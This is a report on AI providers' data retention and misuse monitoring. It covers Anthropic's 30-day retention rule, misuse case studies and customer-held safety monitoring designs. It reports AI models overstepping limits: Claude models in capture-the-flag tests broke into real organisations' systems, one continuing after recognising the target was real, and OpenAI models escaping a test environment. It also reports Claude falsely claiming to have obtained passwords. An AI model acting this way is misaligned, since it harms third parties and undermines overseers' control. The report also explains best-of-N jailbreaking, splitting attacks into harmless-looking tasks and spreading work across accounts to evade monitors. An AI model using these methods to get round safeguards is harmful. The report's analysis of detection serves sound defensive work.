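Enclaves work well for question-and-answer tests but less well for testing an agent with a live internet connection, because the enclave has to block or tightly restrict outgoing messages. UK AISI could perhaps put a simulated network inside an enclave, but both sides would then have much more code to review.

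Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But in their design, the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so catching a later change would probably require further checks.

An enclave also removes the logs that a developer wants for security, so the developer could not see the prompts if a tester misused a version without safeguards. Although the enclave can keep a government's questions from Google, it doesn't control what happens to the results once the tester has them, and one agency could pass a finding to another.

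CAISI is at least studying the approach. On 27 March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping a model, dataset or benchmark confidential. The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards and does not commit any developer to such tests.

### When an agency is a customer

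Government agencies also use AI models for their own work, and the terms for testers do not cover that use. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 deals with testing, while section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies and state and local authorities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order does not specify how long a provider may keep an agency's prompts, so that depends on the provider's terms and the agency's contract.

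Anthropic's general policy for Covered Models has no stated exception for government agencies. If an agency used Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock to look for flaws in its own network, its prompts and the model's answers would be stored for at least 30 days under the general terms. The stored text could describe weaknesses the agency had not yet repaired. An agency may have negotiated different terms, and Anthropic says the rule affects only organisations that already had zero data retention.

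An agency that needs zero retention can request it for older Claude models. Anthropic also offers it temporarily to eligible customers who use the Fable models for their "own internal business applications". It is unclear whether government work counts.

None of this gives the government access to other customers' prompts. Section 3 of the order provides for access to models and does not mention customer content, and NIST likewise describes CAISI's agreements as giving access to models. The agreements also cover testing after release, when a provider may hold millions of customer prompts, but testers do not need those prompts because they can send their own. Only the full text of the agreements could show whether they allow more access.

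## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring that all inputs to the two models and all their outputs be stored for 30 days. The requirement overrides zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which some customers had negotiated to avoid such storage.

### Who had to change something

Those two models were the first on Anthropic's list of Covered Models. Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 31 August, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

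Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats and API traffic. Only organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR) had anything to configure, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

To use a Covered Model, a ZDR customer that buys directly from Anthropic has to turn on retention for a workspace, a part of its account with its own settings. Its other workspaces keep ZDR. ZDR is unavailable in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model, so a firm that uses Fable 5 for one job and an older model for confidential work needs separate workspaces to keep ZDR for the confidential work.

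### Where each platform stores the data

The rule was most disruptive on Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). With earlier Claude models, customers' data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting that let Amazon share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

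Anthropic, however, was telling Bedrock customers by July that retained data stayed in AWS. Yet Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that the sharing setting was still compulsory when its writer tried the model on 5 July. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Amazon instead required a new setting, under which Amazon staff carry out any human review. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the sharing setting as a legacy option that shares nothing. It is unclear whether Amazon passed any customer's content to Anthropic in the meantime.

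Google Cloud stores prompts and responses in the region the customer has chosen, but requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google says that it and the model providers both use automated tools to analyse the logs, so the sharing requirement and Anthropic's statement could both be true if Anthropic's tools run in Google's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to create a separate subscription for these models. Anthropic does not specify which company then holds the data.

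| Where the customer buys Claude | Who holds the stored data | Who may read it | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or on AWS | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | At least 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud | Authorised Google staff; the terms for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also require sharing with Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
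| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated | Not stated | At least 30 days |

Despite their similar names, "Claude Platform on AWS" leaves data with Anthropic, while "Amazon Bedrock" leaves it with Amazon. A company that wants Anthropic to hold nothing would therefore have to choose Bedrock. Amazon stores content wherever it processes the request, so a European firm that allows processing in other regions could have its prompts stored outside Europe.

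The setting also works differently on Bedrock, where retention depends on the model. A customer can turn retention on for Fable 5, and Amazon will still store nothing from Claude Opus 4.8. If a customer's setting forbids retention, Amazon refuses requests to Fable 5 and returns an error.

### What happens to a stored conversation

Automated systems check each stored conversation for harmful content. If they flag one, an approved Anthropic reviewer can open it, and every access is logged. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs of access and encrypt the data with customer-managed keys. Google does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customer-managed keys.

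The conditions for human review are less clear on Bedrock. AWS says in its data retention guide that its staff may review content from any request to Fable 5, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

Anthropic automatically deletes conversations with its Covered Models after 30 days, except for flagged content and anything the law requires it to keep. Its pages on these models do not specify how long it keeps flagged content, but the two-year limit in its general business terms probably applies. Amazon and Google both give 30 days as the maximum and do not mention a longer period for flagged traffic, so Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation much longer than either of them does.

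Keeping flagged sessions longer could affect a lot of innocent work. Anthropic says Fable 5's guardrails divert a request to an older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). If every such session counted as flagged, a firm with 10,000 sessions a month could have almost 500 of them stored beyond the 30 days. Anthropic has not said whether these sessions count as flagged.

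### What a series of requests reveals

Anthropic's case for the rule rests on cross-request detection, and its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, the repeated rewording of one forbidden prompt.

Take an invented case. A model's safeguards block a request for attack code, but each reworded version has a 0.5% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 500 versions fail is 0.995^500, or about 8%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

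1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%.

A safeguard that blocks 99.5% of attempts fails against an attacker who keeps trying. If the provider noticed the pattern and closed the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be only about 10%. This estimate treats attempts as independent, but real attempts are not fully so. Similar wordings may all fail for the same reason, which helps the provider, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

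A classifier that scores each request separately blocks about 497 of the 500 versions and passes two or three as harmless, with nothing to mark them as part of an attack. A system that compares the whole series can detect that the versions the classifier passed closely resemble hundreds of blocked ones from the same account.

This example supports the rule less than it first appears to. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps classifier results, so it could count 497 blocked requests from one account and close the account without the June rule. Under that rule, Anthropic also keeps the requests that no classifier flagged, including the few that got through. An investigator could use those few to learn what the attacker obtained.

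The unflagged requests matter more in Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. An intruder might ask a model to list the services running on a network, then to write a script that tries passwords, and later to sort several thousand files by commercial value. An administrator, a security tester and an office manager might each have a legitimate reason to make one of these requests, but together and in that order they suggest data theft. If no single request is suspicious enough to flag, ZDR leaves no record of the sequence to examine afterwards.

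An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. The wording or the target of the requests may then be the only link between the accounts, and a count of blocked requests per account would miss that link. Such links are also harder to detect when the stored data is divided among cloud companies. AWS does not share Bedrock content with Anthropic, so neither company would have the full text of a campaign that used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform.

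At launch, Anthropic also said the rule would help it find and reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that its safeguards block. But a wrongly blocked request has usually raised a flag, and Anthropic could already keep flagged sessions even under ZDR. The stronger argument for the rule is therefore that it also keeps harmless-looking requests that are part of an attack and may not raise a flag.

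### How the promises changed

Anthropic's launch announcement promised not to use the data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". A participant quoted this promise in the discussion under *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (lebovic, 2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The post linked to Anthropic's help page, and a copy of the post preserves the page's text from launch day. Anthropic had changed several passages by July.

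| Subject | Help page on 9 June | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff can read a conversation | Only if flagged for "potential serious harm", or if the customer asks in writing | Not by default; only through a controlled path, "for example" after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention of this |
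| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Content in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Flagged content, or content that the law requires it to keep |

Most of these changes give Anthropic more discretion. Adding "for example" makes the closed list of reasons for access open-ended, and the word "serious" has been removed. An automated flag is also an easier condition to meet than an investigation, which presumably a person has to decide to open. Anthropic's separate page listing the Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation, so its two current pages give different conditions for keeping content longer.

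The page with the list gives the period as "at least 30 days". Anthropic refers readers to its general privacy pages for how it uses the data, and does not repeat the launch promise. It may have wanted only to avoid repeating a policy, and no evidence has emerged that it has used the data for anything except safety. But on the current pages, Anthropic says that retention supports safety work, which is weaker than promising to use the data for nothing else.

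### What binds Anthropic by contract

A help page can change quickly, so a customer's lawyers will look mainly at the contract. Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which was already in force in July, provides that Anthropic "may retain and perform safety reviews on" inputs, outputs and other data about a customer's use of Covered Models. The section expressly overrides any ZDR commitment, sets no maximum retention period, and does not restrict the data to safety uses.

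Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* fill some of the gap by stating that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The launch promise covered only "new Claude models", which left room to train a safety classifier on the stored prompts. Read literally, the commercial terms prohibit that too, unless the customer has opted in. The difference has practical consequences because an archived set of Anthropic terms, separate from the commercial ones, let the company use flagged conversations to improve its detection of misuse, including through training.

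The commercial terms also treat customer content as confidential. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and may share it only with staff, agents and advisers who need to know it. That would rule out selling the prompts or showing them to a customer's competitor. The terms are less clear about uses closer to Anthropic's business. For instance, they forbid customers from building a competing product, so Anthropic might claim a right to search stored prompts for signs of one. It is debatable whether such a search would be a "safety review".

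Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) restricts the use of personal data further, allowing Anthropic to process it only on the customer's behalf, to provide or maintain the service and as the customer has instructed. The permitted activities include maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service, which probably covers looking for misuse. The addendum also lets Anthropic keep customer data after a contract ends if necessary "to combat harmful use", again without a maximum period.

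Google's written terms are stricter. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for the "sole purpose" of ensuring safe and compliant use. But compliant use includes following "any other contract terms such as use restrictions", so even this purpose extends beyond dangerous misuse.

The commercial terms let a customer ask Anthropic to promptly destroy the customer's confidential information, with exceptions for legal duties and backups. A firm could make that request the day after using Fable 5, but Section F of the service-specific terms would probably override it, because those terms prevail over the commercial terms where the two conflict.

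Anthropic can change the commercial terms only with 30 days' notice and not retroactively. Both limits protect customers. If Anthropic announced looser rules on 1 March, they would take effect on 31 March, when it should have deleted nearly all the unflagged content it held on 1 March. A customer who disliked the new rules could stop using the models before then. Anthropic would keep flagged content longer, but the old terms should still govern it.

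Enforcement is harder. A customer may audit Anthropic's compliance with the data addendum, usually at its own expense and no more than once a year. The commercial terms generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A small firm whose most valuable source code leaked might recover only a fraction of its loss.

### What customers objected to

Regulated businesses had the most difficulty with the rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is too broad, because the GDPR concerns personal data and allows storage that has a proper legal basis. Anthropic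 also lets some customers use Covered Models under the contract that American health law requires for handling patient records. But a bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside supplier would keep their documents, and storing them for even one day could breach that promise.

Microsoft is the only customer Willing names as having restricted internal use. The restriction is striking because Microsoft also sells Fable 5 to others through Foundry. One anonymous user in the discussion under lebovic's post wrote that their employer would not allow the new models. This is thin evidence, but it fits the pattern.

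Security analysts objected to the loss of separation between Amazon and Anthropic. Many firms had chosen Bedrock because their contract was with Amazon and Anthropic never received their prompts. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argues that without this separation, Bedrock is just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". The objection was sound in June, but Amazon largely met it by September, when it moved human review to its own staff. Amazon still stores text that it previously did not.

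Forrester, an advisory firm, objected that the rule cancelled protections customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. It also noted that Executive Order 14409 uses the same 30-day period, and suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent. The match is probably a coincidence, because the order's 30 days apply to unreleased models.

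A commenter under lebovic's post worried that if flagged content can be kept beyond 30 days, whoever designs the classifier decides how much Anthropic keeps. An overly broad classifier could flag ordinary work, and the contract doesn't limit what Anthropic may flag. A customer might eventually discover this through the audit rights, but would have to suspect it first.

Some of the reaction was favorable. Anthropic's launch-day page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. These are weak evidence of general opinion, because Anthropic selected the quotations and Databricks builds products for its own customers on Anthropic's models. They show, however, that a large payments company could accept the rule publicly.

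Anthropic responded in September after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers. It told them it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. It also said it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including cases in which someone had stolen or misused an enterprise customer's credentials. These cases are a good reason not to exempt a firm because of its reputation. Someone using a hospital's stolen password looks to Anthropic like the hospital, which may not know about the theft.

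But Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their internal applications while it prepared a system that would store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. On Bedrock, the temporary arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026. Retention remains the default, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 in November, so Willing's headline that Anthropic is dropping the requirement overstates the change. The exemption suggests that Anthropic can tolerate losing cross-request detection for some customers for a few months, even though those customers' passwords can also be stolen.

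### Why 30 days?

Anthropic's help pages explain why it needs to store requests but not why it needs to keep them for 30 days. At launch, Anthropic also published a technical white paper on its threat model and privacy controls. Forrester's summary of the paper mentions the cases in which Anthropic keeps data longer, but it doesn't mention any calculation behind the standard period.

The right retention period depends on how slowly attackers work. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a campaign produces one revealing request every five days and an analyst needs four of them to recognise it. The four requests span 15 days, so a 30-day archive would hold all of them, while a seven-day archive would never hold more than two. If the attacker slowed to one request every 12 days, the four would span 36 days and a 30-day archive would be too short. A 90-day archive would be long enough in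 both cases.

An archive of a day or two would usually be enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, because software can send 500 variations of a prompt in an afternoon. Only slower campaigns would justify keeping data for 30 days.

Longer storage also increases the privacy risk, because a thief who broke into the archive would find more text. At a steady rate of use, a 90-day archive holds three times as much text as a 30-day one and nearly 13 times as much as a seven-day one.

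Anthropic most likely chose 30 days for convenience. Its ordinary API terms already used that period, as did OpenAI's, so Anthropic could extend an existing practice to its ZDR customers. Other providers' practices vary, so they don't show that any one period is right. Google keeps suspicious prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Amazon stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, while Google stores all traffic to OpenAI's newest models for the same period.

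Anthropic's statement about attempted misuse is evidence that attackers exist, and the company has described campaigns that it detected. But neither shows how many of those campaigns it would have missed if it had kept data for less time. Anthropic could answer that without exposing any customer by publishing how many days usually pass between a campaign's first request and the request that leads to its detection.

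## What stored records have revealed about misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they have stopped, and these are the best public evidence on whether stored records help. The reports are biased, because each company picks its own cases and outsiders never see the campaigns it missed. Nearly all of Anthropic's cases also predate its June 2026 retention rule or involve models the rule doesn't cover. These cases are therefore better evidence that records are useful than that Anthropic needed to start keeping them for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

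### An espionage campaign split into small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

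The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside its own software, which split each attack into small technical jobs. One copy of Claude might test a password while another listed the services on a network. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

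Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but does not say which system flagged it. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Traffic data, including request rates of several operations per second, helped show that Claude was working largely on its own. The investigators needed the text itself to learn the operators' cover story and to see that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

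The real-time checks in place in September 2025 did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers, so they might do better now. A provider can also count requests without storing their text, and the request rates alone might have alerted Anthropic to the campaign. But a real security firm running automated tests would also produce high rates, so investigators probably needed some text to tell the two apart. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is impossible to judge whether a week's text would have been enough.

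Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or say how many accounts it banned. It also published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the group used, which other companies could have looked for in their own logs.

### Model copying through thousands of accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns.

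| Company accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not given |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July 2026 |
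| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

A limit on each account's use would not have caught all of this. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. That averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, so Anthropic had to find links between the accounts.

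Anthropic found many of those links in metadata. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic, and request metadata allowed Anthropic to trace them to particular researchers. Anthropic could have banned many of the accounts for fraud on that evidence alone. But the resellers that run such networks mix requests meant to copy a model with unrelated ones, so Anthropic needed the prompts to establish what the accounts were being used for. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations of it suggest an attempt to copy the model.

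A few days of stored text would probably have been enough to see that pattern. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also has classifiers designed to detect copying, but it has not said how much they would catch without an archive.

One episode resembles best-of-N jailbreaking. According to Anthropic, a company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic could have detected the experiment by counting failed requests, but it would have needed the text to identify which techniques to block.

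Only one of the September cases involved a Covered Model. In that case, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model. The model's safeguards succeeded, and Anthropic does not credit the archive with any part in that.

Bans had a limited effect because Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first. Anthropic also passed technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and says some of them had seen the same actors. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI's statement partly supports Anthropic's account, but OpenAI also wants to stop rivals copying its models, and outsiders can't check the exchange counts.

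Anthropic argues that copied models lose their safeguards. This is a fair safety concern, but copying also threatens Anthropic's revenue. The investigation affected the privacy of Xiaomi's users too. Xiaomi had fed their conversations into Claude, so Anthropic ended up with names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people who had chosen a different provider.

### A refused request and a later progress report

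OpenAI's best-documented case began with a single ChatGPT account, which the company linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account.

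The refusal denied the user OpenAI's help, but neither it nor account metadata could have shown that the campaign had started anyway. The status report described the operation in enough detail that a classifier might have caught it without the user's history. The earlier request also proved that the same user had been involved in the planning. A seven-day archive would no longer have held that request by the end of October unless it had been flagged and kept.

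Even 30 days of retention might barely have been enough. OpenAI was still checking public posts on 28 November, about six weeks after the first request, so if a 30-day limit applied, it must have flagged or copied the request before then. But ChatGPT normally keeps conversations until the user deletes them, so the case has little bearing on how long a provider should keep business customers' API traffic.

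Outsiders can check more here than in Anthropic's cases. The status report named a hashtag, and OpenAI found it on several public sites alongside images attacking Takaichi. The user also described spreading false claims that a dissident had died, and the broadcaster Voice of America had reported such claims in 2023. These matches make the account credible, although they do not prove who made the posts. The Takaichi campaign seems to have had little effect, since the most popular video OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had four views.

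OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation whose users also had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed their security precautions. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from routine paperwork, which a classifier built to catch dangerous requests could easily miss.

Stored prompts are less reliable as evidence of what happened outside the chat. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a romance scam on Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

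A provider may also learn of misuse from someone else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Stored records help with such a lead only if the provider still has the relevant ones when it arrives, which is an argument for keeping records longer than automated detection needs.

### What zero data retention hid in a biology case

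A case from May 2026 comes closest to a comparison between zero-data-retention (ZDR) and stored traffic. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content of their requests. But its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, and from those accounts Anthropic learned that the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

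This case supports Anthropic's position, since zero data retention (ZDR) hid the scientists' work while stored traffic exposed the platform behind it. But a real-time classifier made the first detection, and much of the rest was discovered because the developers were careless. Storing the scientists' own requests would have shown what else they asked, though nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much of it was dangerous. It would not have stopped them from using the competitor's model.

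Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other laboratories and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic concluded that safe access to such abilities requires checks on users and institutions and the "rudimentary observability provided by data retention". It withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect scientists who may have meant no harm, so no one can check the case independently.

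Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Such a search can find work that no classifier blocked, but it also exposes a good deal of innocent research to investigators. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 it would have missed with a shorter archive.

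### When each request looks harmless

A fraud case from April 2026 supports the claim that some misuse cannot be detected from a single exchange. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic says the studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary companion app and that no single exchange revealed the deception.

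That may be slightly overstated, because the instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. A real-time classifier could look for such instructions, although it would probably also catch harmless role-playing apps. Anthropic mentions examining a sample of the exchanges, which suggests that a provider might be able to recognise a fraud this large from a small random sample of stored conversations, without keeping every customer's text.

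Anthropic makes a similar claim about a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain restricted goods through other countries. Each request for a quote or a supplier seemed ordinary. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls, so a classifier run on one of those briefings might have detected the purpose immediately.

The cyber cases give mixed evidence on how long to keep text. One attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, so a seven-day archive would have held only part of that activity. In another intrusion, the attacker started with a single stolen token and gained full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. Reviewing the stored requests the next morning could have helped the victim recover, but only a check during the attack could have stopped it.

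### Transcripts of the developers' own tests

Stored records have been most clearly decisive in developers' own tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

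In each incident, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had given it internet access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

A log of network connections would have shown the break-ins, but the transcripts also included the models' written reasoning, so investigators could see how each model had interpreted its situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

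The earliest incidents dated from April, so a strict 30-day limit would have deleted their transcripts before the review. Anthropic had held those transcripts for up to three months without noticing the problem, but it found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. This suggests the delay came from a lack of review rather than a lack of data.

These tests provide little evidence about customer content. Anthropic and its testing partner wrote the tasks, and the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so Anthropic could keep the transcripts for years without storing a patient's notes or a client's contract. Its staff also knew what the model was supposed to be doing, whereas an analyst reading a customer's requests has to guess. The tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released models, and Anthropic says these safeguards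 would have blocked the attacks.

Outside review is easier for the same reasons. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review in which METR, an independent testing organisation, would have access to all the transcripts. It could hardly give METR the same access to its customers' conversations.

### The missing measurements

Neither company appears to have published a detection rate or false-positive rate for cross-request analysis, or a comparison of misuse found in stored traffic with misuse found under ZDR. There therefore appears to be no public measure of how much stored records help detect misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it found them through both automated safeguards and investigations, so the total doesn't show how many it would have missed without stored text.

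A detection rate would mean little without a false-positive rate. Suppose that 20 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are malicious and a system catches 18 of them, a 90% detection rate. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent accounts, it produces about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of the flagged accounts are malicious. Human reviewers would then read the conversations of many innocent customers for each attacker they found.

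Anthropic could use campaigns it has already investigated to measure the benefit of storing text for longer. It could rerun its detection systems on metadata alone, then with one, seven and 30 days of text, and publish how many campaigns and innocent accounts each version flagged. The test would leave out campaigns that Anthropic never discovered.

The closest thing to an official answer on how long providers need to keep records suggests a short period. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". However, he was explaining why providers monitor across requests, not proposing a limit.

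## Monitoring data the customer holds: the OpenAI and Anthropic designs

Cross-request detection requires stored text, but the provider doesn't have to store it. On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). In both designs, the customer can keep the prompts and outputs in its own storage while automated systems search them for signs of misuse. If the systems find any, they send a safety signal, a short notice that leaves out the text.

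Both companies wanted to keep business customers who insist on zero data retention (ZDR). In June, Anthropic had overridden these customers' ZDR agreements for its Covered Models, and OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. Anthropic predicted in a report that its rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

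"Zero" in these products refers only to what the provider keeps. Customers who use the new systems have to keep a copy of their conversations for the software to search, which ordinary ZDR doesn't require of anyone. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

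### One series of requests under Private Safety Processing

Suppose someone with a payments company's login uses an OpenAI model for a week. On Monday they ask how a popular file-transfer program checks passwords. On Tuesday they ask for code that sends the program malformed login messages. On Thursday they paste in a crash report and ask what caused it, and on Saturday they ask for a script that sends the same message to 400 internet addresses.

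A security researcher might make any of the first three requests, and an administrator testing the company's own servers might make the fourth. Made in that order, the four requests suggest that someone has found a flaw and is about to exploit it. OpenAI gave a similar example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

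OpenAI's existing checks examine each request as it arrives and, in this example, let all four through. The prompts and answers go into storage that the payments company controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy after processing them. Customers must set up this storage themselves and meet OpenAI's other technical requirements.

PSP then analyses the stored requests together. OpenAI did not say in its preview how many days of requests the system covers or how often it runs.

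If PSP detects the pattern on Saturday, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. The payments company receives a fuller alert and can look up the four requests in its own records. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still cannot read the requests. If OpenAI suspends the account, the payments company can appeal and may choose to send some of the text as evidence that the work was legitimate.

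OpenAI therefore has to make a serious decision with very little information. A criminal and a hired security tester could produce the same signal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details of how it would handle false positives. An innocent customer might struggle to win an appeal without showing OpenAI the text that PSP was meant to keep private.

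### When OpenAI stores the data instead

OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the content, called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off"). OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after notifying them in writing. It then keeps those customers' content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Staff may not review the logs unless the law requires it.

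OpenAI may keep and read flagged content, which it calls Safety Retention, only in cases of severe risk, but its right to impose Private Retention is not limited to such cases. OpenAI said in August that it had designed PSP so that it could continue to offer ZDR, but a customer that needs ZDR on a particular model should get OpenAI to commit to it in the contract.

Who holds the encryption keys is less clear. OpenAI's August preview left them with the customer, but the developer documentation does not repeat this for Private Retention and refers readers to an appendix of the PSP technical white paper. The exception for legally required review is also hard to reconcile with keys that only the customer can use, because OpenAI could then hand over only encrypted text unless the customer helped decrypt it.

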